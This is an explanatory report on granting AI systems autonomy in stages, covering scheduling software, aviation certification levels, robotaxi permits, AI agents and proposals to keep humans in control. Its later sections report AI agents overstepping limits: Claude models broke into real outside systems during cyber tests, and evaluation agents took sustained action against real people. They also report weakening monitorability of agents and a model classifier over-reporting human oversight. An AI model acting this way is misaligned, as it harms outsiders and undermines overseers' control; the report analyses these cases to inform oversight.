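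The company needs separate evidence that the software stays within the limit on rest-period breaches. During three months of advisory use, a simple program can compare every planned shift with the legal minimum rest period. The software passes if 30,000 decisions contain no breach. It would be better to keep the program running permanently and have it block any shift that breaches the minimum, which comes closer to combating the risk at source.

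It should be easier to reduce a system's authority than to increase it. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, a system needs at least three review cycles before its first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. With monthly reviews, it would take at least 16 months to reach the highest level. A critical error or a shortage of people to check the system leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without formal approval.

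*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) similarly makes promotion depend on evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, while demotion is automatic. The evidence includes how often people correct the system's output. Because a low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking, the paper recommends occasionally testing them with planted errors. Its small pilot measured the quality of an AI system's advice, so it does not show whether the promotion rule works.

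For shift planning, the company could return to the advisory level if:

- the software breaches a minimum rest period even once
- a monthly check of 1,000 random decisions finds 12 or more errors
- managers catch fewer than 10% of planted errors
- no trained manager is available to use the veto.

The threshold in the second condition needs some calculation. With a true error rate of 0.5%, the monthly check would find 12 or more errors by chance, and so raise a false alarm, about once in 15 years. If the rate returned to 2%, the first monthly check would detect it about 98% of the time. A threshold of six errors would cause a false alarm every few months, and managers would soon ignore the alarms. The company also has to make sure its managers can still handle 10,000 approvals a month if that work suddenly returns to them.

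### Rare disasters and errors that come together

The method works best for frequent, moderate harms. Suppose one planning decision in a million contributes to a fatal forklift accident. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than this, the company would need three million clean cases, which would take 25 years to collect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the same problem in tests that try to provoke AI models into harmful answers. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But if rates of 0.1% and 0.05% seemed equally likely beforehand, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%.

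Running more of the same tests will not solve this for very rare harms. Kaur recommends tests that separate safe from unsafe systems more sharply. If an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, one pass gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. The company can construct dangerous situations to test, such as a driver whose licence expired yesterday or who works at both sites on the same day. Such tests find only the dangers that someone has thought of, so where people could die, it is safer to rely on fixed limits that the software cannot override.

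The rule of three also requires independent cases, and shifts are rarely independent. If the software plans each week from a single order forecast, 30,000 decisions depend on only 13 forecasts. Thirteen weeks without an error support only the claim that bad forecasts occur in fewer than about one week in five. Errors that share a cause also occur together, so an average of 80 a month could mean none from January to November and 960 in December, when managers have the least time to veto decisions.

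Srivastava and Sah discuss an extreme case from August 2012, when a configuration error at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code. The firm's software lost $440 million in 45 minutes before people stopped it. They calculate that the probability of failure was about 98%, but a single loss is not an average, so they can't infer from it how likely the failure was. The case does show how quickly errors can accumulate when a system acts alone. A cap on how many shifts the scheduling software may change in a day would limit the damage even if nobody had predicted the cause.

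Burton and McDermid also warn that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk when a system or its environment changes. They recommend choosing risk indicators at deployment, monitoring them in use and adjusting the targets as use grows. If the company added a third site and made 15,000 decisions a month, the same software and the same managers would cause 50% more harmful errors. A new site, a major software update or a new type of contract should therefore lead to a new assessment, even if every monthly check has gone well.

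### What the numbers leave out, and who chooses them

Expected harm adds all effects into one total, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any wrong. Suppose a new version of the software cuts harmful errors from 80 to 50 but stops offering weekend overtime to women with children. Expected harm falls, but better rotas for other people do not make the discrimination acceptable. Teichmann points out that deciding how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable requires political and ethical judgement. The company should treat rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination as conditions that every version has to meet, and check them separately. It will still need statistics to find out whether overtime offers differ between groups, but it should not use them to trade discrimination against fewer errors.

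The assessor's choices can also decide the outcome. With an error rate of 1.3%, an assumed catch rate of 40% at the veto level gives 78 harmful errors, just under the ceiling, while the 20% used in the example gives 104. A manager who wants to save time on approvals has a reason to prefer 40%, and the software's provider has a reason to test the software in quiet weeks. Srivastava and Sah suggest that the developer should be responsible mainly for the failure rate and the deployer for how many failures cause harm. This division is sensible, but each party then depends on a number the other produced.

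The 1989 directive provides some protection against a biased assessment. The company must designate capable people for health and safety work and give them enough time, and it must not put them at a disadvantage for doing it. Hiring outside experts does not relieve the company of responsibility. Workers' safety representatives can see the assessment and propose measures, so they could ask where the 40% came from and demand a test with planted errors before the software publishes its first rota.

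## How aircraft systems and driverless cars are allowed more autonomy

In the shift-planning example, the company itself tested its software and decided how much authority to give it. Makers of aircraft systems and driverless cars need permission from a regulator, which examines their evidence before each increase in autonomy and can refuse.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in the machine's performance. It reports that the US Department of Transportation no longer assumed that an autonomous vehicle needs a human in control, while some states still required a safety driver.

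### Who has authority in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval. It sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two sublevels.

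| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full | Landing the aircraft while the pilot can still abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions by itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
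| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person if necessary | Limited | Drones that one operator supervises as a fleet |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A drone that flies with nobody watching |

At EASA's Level 2, the pilot can intervene in everything the system does and remains accountable for the flight, while at Level 3A the operator can override the system only where safety or security requires it. These levels are more informative than the label "human on the loop", which would cover both a pilot who watches an automatic landing and an operator who gets information from a drone only when an alarm goes off.

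Levels 2A and 2B differ in how the pilot and the system divide the work. During a descent, for example, the system might control the speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies) and leaves the throttle alone. The designers fix this division beforehand at Level 2A, but at Level 2B the pilot and the system can change it during the flight, so both need to keep track at every moment of which one is doing what.

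A system's level depends on the most it can do, even if it usually does less. If the level is in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher one. If Ana's warehouse followed this rule, its software for handling leave requests would count as acting alone because it refused requests by itself in August, even though it advised managers for eleven months.

### The evidence EASA wants

An applicant first describes who will use the system, for which tasks, and in what conditions. This description includes the operational domain, meaning the limits within which the system should work, such as types of weather or airport. It must also cover situations where the system performs badly. The applicant must then show that the risk is no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

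This is harder for machine learning than for ordinary software, because engineers can trace ordinary code back to written requirements, but a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the data are correct and representative, that the training worked as intended, and that the model performs well on data not used in training.

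The evidence must cover the whole domain. One approach is to divide the domain into small cells, each a combination of conditions, and check that every cell has enough data. Three conditions with ten bands each produce 1,000 cells, while ten conditions produce ten billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes proving complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle for this reason. A company can simplify the task by asking for permission to operate in a narrower domain, such as only in daylight at airports with long runways.

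At Level 2, the applicant also needs evidence of how the pilot and the system work together. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a workable human role with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems. It says that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities should ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal situations as well as normal ones.

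Limits on AI in aircraft also depend on how serious a failure would be. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions whose failure would not affect safety. For now, EASA accepts supervised machine learning (training on labelled examples) on aircraft only in functions below level B. Even an AI system that only advises the pilot can therefore be unacceptable if bad advice could bring down the aircraft.

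EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. If a model kept learning in service, the aircraft could soon be flying with software nobody had assessed. Even with a fixed model, the operator has to keep assessing safety with data from real flights, because conditions can change.

### What EASA can approve now

As of December 2026, EASA has guidance for approving Level 1 and Level 2 systems within these limits, but not yet for Level 3. It also has no binding AI rules for all of aviation. Instead, it has applied its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, as it explained in its 2023 roadmap. Special conditions are requirements written for a particular design when existing rules don't cover a new feature.

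In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots when a landing aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A system that only gives warnings leaves the decision with the pilot.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposed rules adapt the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation.

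Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, on operations where the person is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft proposes two forms of oversight for this level: remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate technical system monitors in the person's place.

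Delegating oversight to software could make flights safer, because software doesn't get tired or bored. But this is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for oversight by people. The people who design and approve the monitoring software have control only before the flight, so nobody would have control during it.

### Driving levels and California's permits

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but the driver does all the driving. At Level 1, the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver has to watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, because it can bring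 the car to a safe stop by itself. However, it only works within a defined domain, such as one city in good weather. A Level 5 system could drive wherever a person could.

SAE levels describe who does the driving but don't measure how well the system drives. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 cars on both city streets and freeways, so a regulator that considered only SAE levels could not distinguish between the two uses.

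California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses three permits for driverless services, and each permit has its own conditions.

| Permit | Who watches the driving | Evidence from the company | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver behind the wheel | Earlier tests under controlled conditions; a training programme for drivers | The driver must be ready to take over at any time |
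| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Tests that match the intended roads and conditions; proof that the car can reach a safe stop | A communication link to the car; a plan for dealing with police and fire crews; notice to local authorities |
| Deployment (public use) | Remote staff, where the service needs them | A summary of test results; certification that the car is safe for public use | The car must stay within its approved domain and record data about crashes |

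Companies also need $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and must report crashes during testing. They need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides. The DMV decides on the permits using evidence that comes mostly from the applicants.

California's DMV recently revised its rules on driverless cars. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of written comments between April 2025 and February 2026. The *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department decided its draft needed further changes after a public hearing in June 2025, attended by manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates and local transport agencies. The original draft would have required a company to drive at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 before opening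 to the public.

### Three cars in a construction closure

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, years after its first driverless rides on city streets. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

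Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May. The company then accepted restrictions, made corrections and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the DMV's conclusion that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working.

On 11 November, six days after the closure incident, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported. Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The order returned the company to the first of California's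 three stages on freeways but left it at the third on city streets. Fortune reported in November that the city service was still providing more than half a million rides a week.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides everywhere else, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause was sensible, since a car that misreads a closure in California may well misread one in Arizona.

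The DMV's ban on freeways is broader than the problem, but it is much easier to enforce than a ban on construction zones alone. Cars that had failed to stay out of a construction zone could hardly enforce that narrower limit themselves, but their software can look up on a map whether a road is a freeway. Other AI systems should also have limits that the system, or someone watching it, can recognise when it reaches them.

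The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV has not publicly said how it will judge this, and the corrections after May evidently did not solve the problem. If the company's cars, with specialists on board, passed 300 closures without entering any, the rule of three would support the claim that they enter fewer than 1% of closures. A fleet that met 500 closures a week could still enter up to five of them. The test would also need independent cases, so three cars passing the same closure should count as one.

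### What 271 million miles can prove

In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported that, over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for comparable drivers. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) reported that the advantage was greater for pedestrians and cyclists, but advised some caution about the method.

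Waymo has an interest in the result, but an independent study also found that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The two percentages differ partly because the studies cover different crashes and distances. Together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the conditions where they have mostly driven.

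Overall crash figures are much weaker evidence about a new setting than about the settings where they were collected. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports an exception in an independent study of Waymo's crashes. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1% of the miles pass construction closures, and the cars crash three times as often as human drivers there but 82% less often everywhere else. If human drivers crash equally often in both settings, the overall reduction is still 79%, which would hide the tripled risk to workers in the closures.

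A count of injury crashes leaves out near misses, such as a car that drives into a construction zone and hits nobody. Those three cars added nothing to Waymo's crash figures, but the next car to do so might hit a worker. The DMV therefore has good reason to consider what the cars did as well as how many people they injured.

Fatal crashes are also too rare for a reliable comparison. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and one death more or less would change the result a lot.

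These figures also suggest that the proposed minimum test distances are too short to show that a driverless car is safer than a person. If human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo's figures imply, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars are no worse. A clean record over 50,000 miles would only support a rate below 60 per million, about 16 times the human rate. Tests over the minimum distance can reveal a car that drives badly, but California's regulators still need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of dangerous situations, before they let a company remove the driver.

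### What Cruise did not tell the DMV

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had not detected that she was underneath. Driverless cars normally pull over to reach a minimum risk state, but here doing so made her injuries worse.

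Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended with the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV said it learned this from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging to the officials.

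On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe for public operation and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business a few weeks later.

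The suspension covered all of Cruise's driverless operations in California, whereas the DMV barred Waymo only from freeways. The difference may partly reflect how far regulators could trust each company's reports. When a company reports a fault accurately, the regulator can restrict the cars only where the fault matters. A regulator that can't trust the reports can't tell where the cars are safe, and any narrow restriction would depend on the same company's information. It can therefore be justified in imposing a wider ban than the withheld fact alone would have warranted.

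### What staged permission depends on

California could remove Waymo from freeways without ending its city service because the permission distinguished between kinds of road. If the permit had simply allowed driverless cars, the DMV would have had to choose between tolerating the fault and stopping half a million rides a week. EASA's operational domain has the same advantage. Employers could write similar limits into their own approvals. For example, the owner of Ana's warehouse could let its software publish the rota without approval in normal weeks but require approval in peak weeks, when the software makes most of its mistakes.

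Regulators also need reports of incidents, including those without injuries, and an independent way to check them. In the Cruise case, the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. In November 2026, a widely shared video showed the Waymo car at the police traffic break. People outside a warehouse can't see a bad rota the way they can film a robotaxi on the road, so workers' representatives need access to the software's logs.

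A regulator doesn't lose revenue when it removes cars from the road, so it can more easily stop a service that is popular and usually works well. A personnel director who has promised savings will find it harder to return the shift-planning software to the advisory level. But regulators depend on the companies' data and expertise, and they can make mistakes. After the incidents in May, the restrictions and corrections the DMV had relied on did not keep the cars out of construction zones.

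A system can go back to a lower level of autonomy only if the previous arrangement still exists. Waymo still had trained specialists who could return to the cars. An airline that had flown for years with one pilot and a virtual co-pilot could not restore two-pilot crews within a week, because it would no longer have enough pilots. A regulator should ask how long each step would take to reverse before allowing it, and could require the company to keep enough trained people to reverse it.

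### Whether caution costs lives

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also causes deaths. At the rates Waymo published, people have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars do every ten million miles. Nobody can identify the victims of a delay, because their crashes look like ordinary traffic accidents. But a regulator can be blamed if a driverless car it approved kills someone, so one that wants to avoid blame may wait too long.

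This objection has some force even in the freeway case. Suppose a pause moves ten million freeway miles from Waymo's cars to human drivers. If Waymo's overall record holds on freeways, the pause causes 31 injury crashes. If its cars in fact crash twice as often as human drivers on freeways, the pause prevents 38. Based on injury crashes alone, the pause would be worthwhile only if the DMV thought the second case at least 45% likely, which three cars in one construction closure and a few similar incidents in May do not establish.

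However, this calculation treats all injury crashes as equally serious. A car that enters a closure at freeway speed could kill several people on foot, so a smaller probability of a crash could justify the pause. It also matters that passengers choose a robotaxi and benefit from it, while construction workers are exposed to its mistakes without choosing to be. Some passengers will take a Waymo along city streets instead of driving on the freeway themselves, so human drivers would take over fewer than ten million miles.

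The objection also relies on safety data that staged permission helped to produce. When Waymo first applied to test without a driver, nobody could have known that its cars would have 82% fewer injury crashes. Cruise's cars were on the same streets with permits from the same department. If California had let every company start at full scale because driverless cars might be safer on average, it would also have exposed the public to the less safe ones.

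*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that aircraft certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, but not the accidents it prevents. EASA's June 2026 draft offers one way to count that benefit. An AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve it. This would allow useful systems into service sooner, but the applicant would first have to prove the benefit, which is difficult before the system has flown.

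Regulators can also shorten delays by announcing in advance what evidence they will accept. The DMV could specify how many different closures Waymo's cars must pass with a specialist on board, and how many mistakes it would tolerate. Waymo could then start collecting that evidence immediately, and the public could check whether the DMV kept the cars off the freeway longer than its own test required.

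## General-purpose AI agents and the demand that humans stay in control

Waymo's permits in California cover one job on listed kinds of road, but general-purpose AI agents have no such built-in limit. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The same agent can both write software and answer customers.

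### One permission, many steps

Suppose the warehouse gives an agent access to its email, rota and personnel records and tells it to find cover for August. The agent might ask drivers to swap weeks, look up who has a forklift licence, get quotes from a temp agency and change the rota. It might also read a driver's medical note to work out when he will be back. Ana's manager approved the goal but none of these steps, and she could hardly have listed them all beforehand. The leave software could also make bad decisions, but it could only grant or refuse leave requests.

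If the job takes 200 actions and the manager spends 48 seconds on each, as she did with leave requests, she needs two hours and 40 minutes to approve work the agent might otherwise have finished in ten minutes. She could check only the final rota, but by then the agent will have sent the emails. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each action has a 1 in 200 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 actions is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

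A manager who approves every action can still miss a problem with the sequence. For example, it is reasonable to email a driver once asking them to give up a free Saturday, but not twelve times in a week.

### How users supervise agents in practice

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents from late 2025 and early 2026. The most detailed results concern Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

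Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that people keep overseeing the agent as they gain experience, but move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the terms used for the leave software, this is a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

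That is plausible, but the figures also have less flattering explanations. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without intervening, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that they did not intervene much more often than beginners. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent probably stop using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Nor does every interruption catch an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

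Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake is probably harder to spot. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop may be lower.

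Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, which is close to the arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues thought had the most potential for safety. But the user depends on the agent to recognise when it needs help, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

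The company argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Spain's AI supervisor, by contrast, wants a person to approve each action in most high-risk uses.

Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can use them without constant approvals, but it is right that constant approvals work poorly, because a manager who has to click "approve" 200 times will soon stop reading. Still, the study shows only that experienced users abandon step-by-step approval. It does not show that they are right to, because it does not compare how much damage agents did under each kind of supervision. Nearly half of the actions in the sample also came from software engineering, where people can test code before anyone uses it, while the warehouse cannot test an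 email to a driver on sick leave before sending it.

A compromise would require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. At the average rate in Anthropic's sample, a job of 200 actions would contain one or two of these. The warehouse's job would contain many more, because finding cover consists largely of sending emails and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The warehouse would have to decide which emails matter enough to check.

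### Authorising an agent by task and risk

Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, points out that agents lack the unspoken limits people bring to their work. A new clerk knows not to read a colleague's medical file even if the cabinet is unlocked. The organisation has to set such limits for an agent from outside.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which sets out the conditions under which an organisation authorises an agent to act. Each profile covers one deployment, so if a warehouse's personnel and purchasing departments used the same agent, each department would need its own profile. The Forum also warns that many of an organisation's agents may run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses, which is another reason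 to authorise and monitor each one.

For the agent that finds cover for August, the warehouse could apply the idea like this:

| Action | What could go wrong | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rota and licence records | Little | Acts alone |
| Email drivers about swaps | Drivers feel pressured | Acts alone, with at most two emails per driver per week |
| Change a shift more than a week away | Wrong cover, but still correctable | Acts alone and notifies the manager |
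| Book temporary drivers | The company pays for people it does not need | Manager approves |
| Open medical records | Breach of privacy | No access |
| Anything not listed | Unknown | Manager approves |

Ana's manager would then have perhaps five decisions to make instead of 200, and could spend several minutes on each. The last row matters most for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list every step it might take.

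The warehouse should enforce as many of these limits as it can outside the agent. A written instruction not to open medical records works only as long as the agent follows it, whereas an account without access to those records blocks the agent however it interprets its instructions. But some limits are hard to enforce this way. An agent without access to medical records could still learn about an illness from a driver's email, and a program that counts emails will not detect that one of them sounds like a threat.

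### Tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as the company wants them to. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

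The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, deliberately gave agents internet access for a test. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and used that access to take sustained action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this was one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests.

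These incidents show that permission given to an agent can rest on a mistake. Anthropic's testers allowed the models to attack because they believed the models could not reach any real systems. This was control before use, in McDermid's sense, and it depended on a belief about the network that turned out to be false. An employer that lets an agent practise on a copy of its rota should likewise check that the copy cannot send real emails, rather than rely on the agent to notice. The incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, since the tests called for hacking and the testers were looking for dangerous abilities.

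### Why agents are becoming harder to oversee

Because agents work faster than people can read, developers often use another AI model to monitor them. This monitor reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that a person or a monitor can detect its undesirable behavior.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute have tracked the conditions needed to monitor AI agents in their tests of new models since May 2026. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also state that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, which makes oversight during use more important.

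This problem is different from automation bias. A manager like Ana's could be alert, well trained and free to override the agent, and still see nothing wrong because the monitor failed to alert her. More time would not help her much either. An organisation that relies on monitoring should therefore retest the monitor whenever it switches to a new model, and should keep the fixed limits on the agent's account even if the monitor has never raised an alarm.

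### Promises, proposals and binding rules

In autumn 2026, several companies and governments responded to such concerns with proposals to keep people in control. As of early December, none of the proposals below was binding law.

| Proposal | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's code of conduct | Its models put human control ahead of finishing a task | Company draft |
| OpenAI's shared standards | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people | Proposal to other developers |
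| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness, outside checks, beneficial use | Aim of the British government |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal regulator that can block dangerous models | Proposed US law |
| MONITOR Act | The same power, plus approval before release | Proposed US law |
| SAFE AI Act | The same power, plus possible limits on capability growth | US discussion draft |

In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide how it develops AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the warehouse's agent could not finish the August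 rota without opening medical records, it would have to leave the rota unfinished.

This ranking is more definite than the 2020 European agreement because it specifies what should happen when control and usefulness conflict. But it describes only how Microsoft wants its models to behave. Training may not produce that behaviour, and the company can change the code at any time. A customer could rely on the ranking only if Microsoft wrote it into a contract or a law required it.

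On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) surpasses people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI developers to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This resembles the staged permits for driverless cars, except that the companies would be agreeing among themselves, whereas California's regulator could restrict Waymo whether or not its competitors accepted the same restriction.

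On the same day, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

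According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Prime Minister Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, but this does not give inspectors a right to see the redacted pages. Britain may not create such a right soon, since Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

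The American proposals would go furthest if Congress passed them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

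The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

Requiring approval before release would not govern how companies test their models, and Anthropic's models entered real systems during tests. Evaluators on the premises might have spotted the faulty connection, and liability would give companies a reason to look for it themselves. Approval also depends on the evidence behind it, and if models become harder to monitor, a regulator will find it harder to tell a safe model from one whose faults the tests missed.

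Existing law already covers some uses of agents. If the warehouse's agent refused Ana's leave by itself, she could try to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and the company would still have to assess the risks to its workers' health. The AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk uses will apply from December 2027. These rules protect people from particular decisions, but were not written to limit how capable AI becomes.

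### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All of these proposals assume that people want to stay in control. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people always should. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

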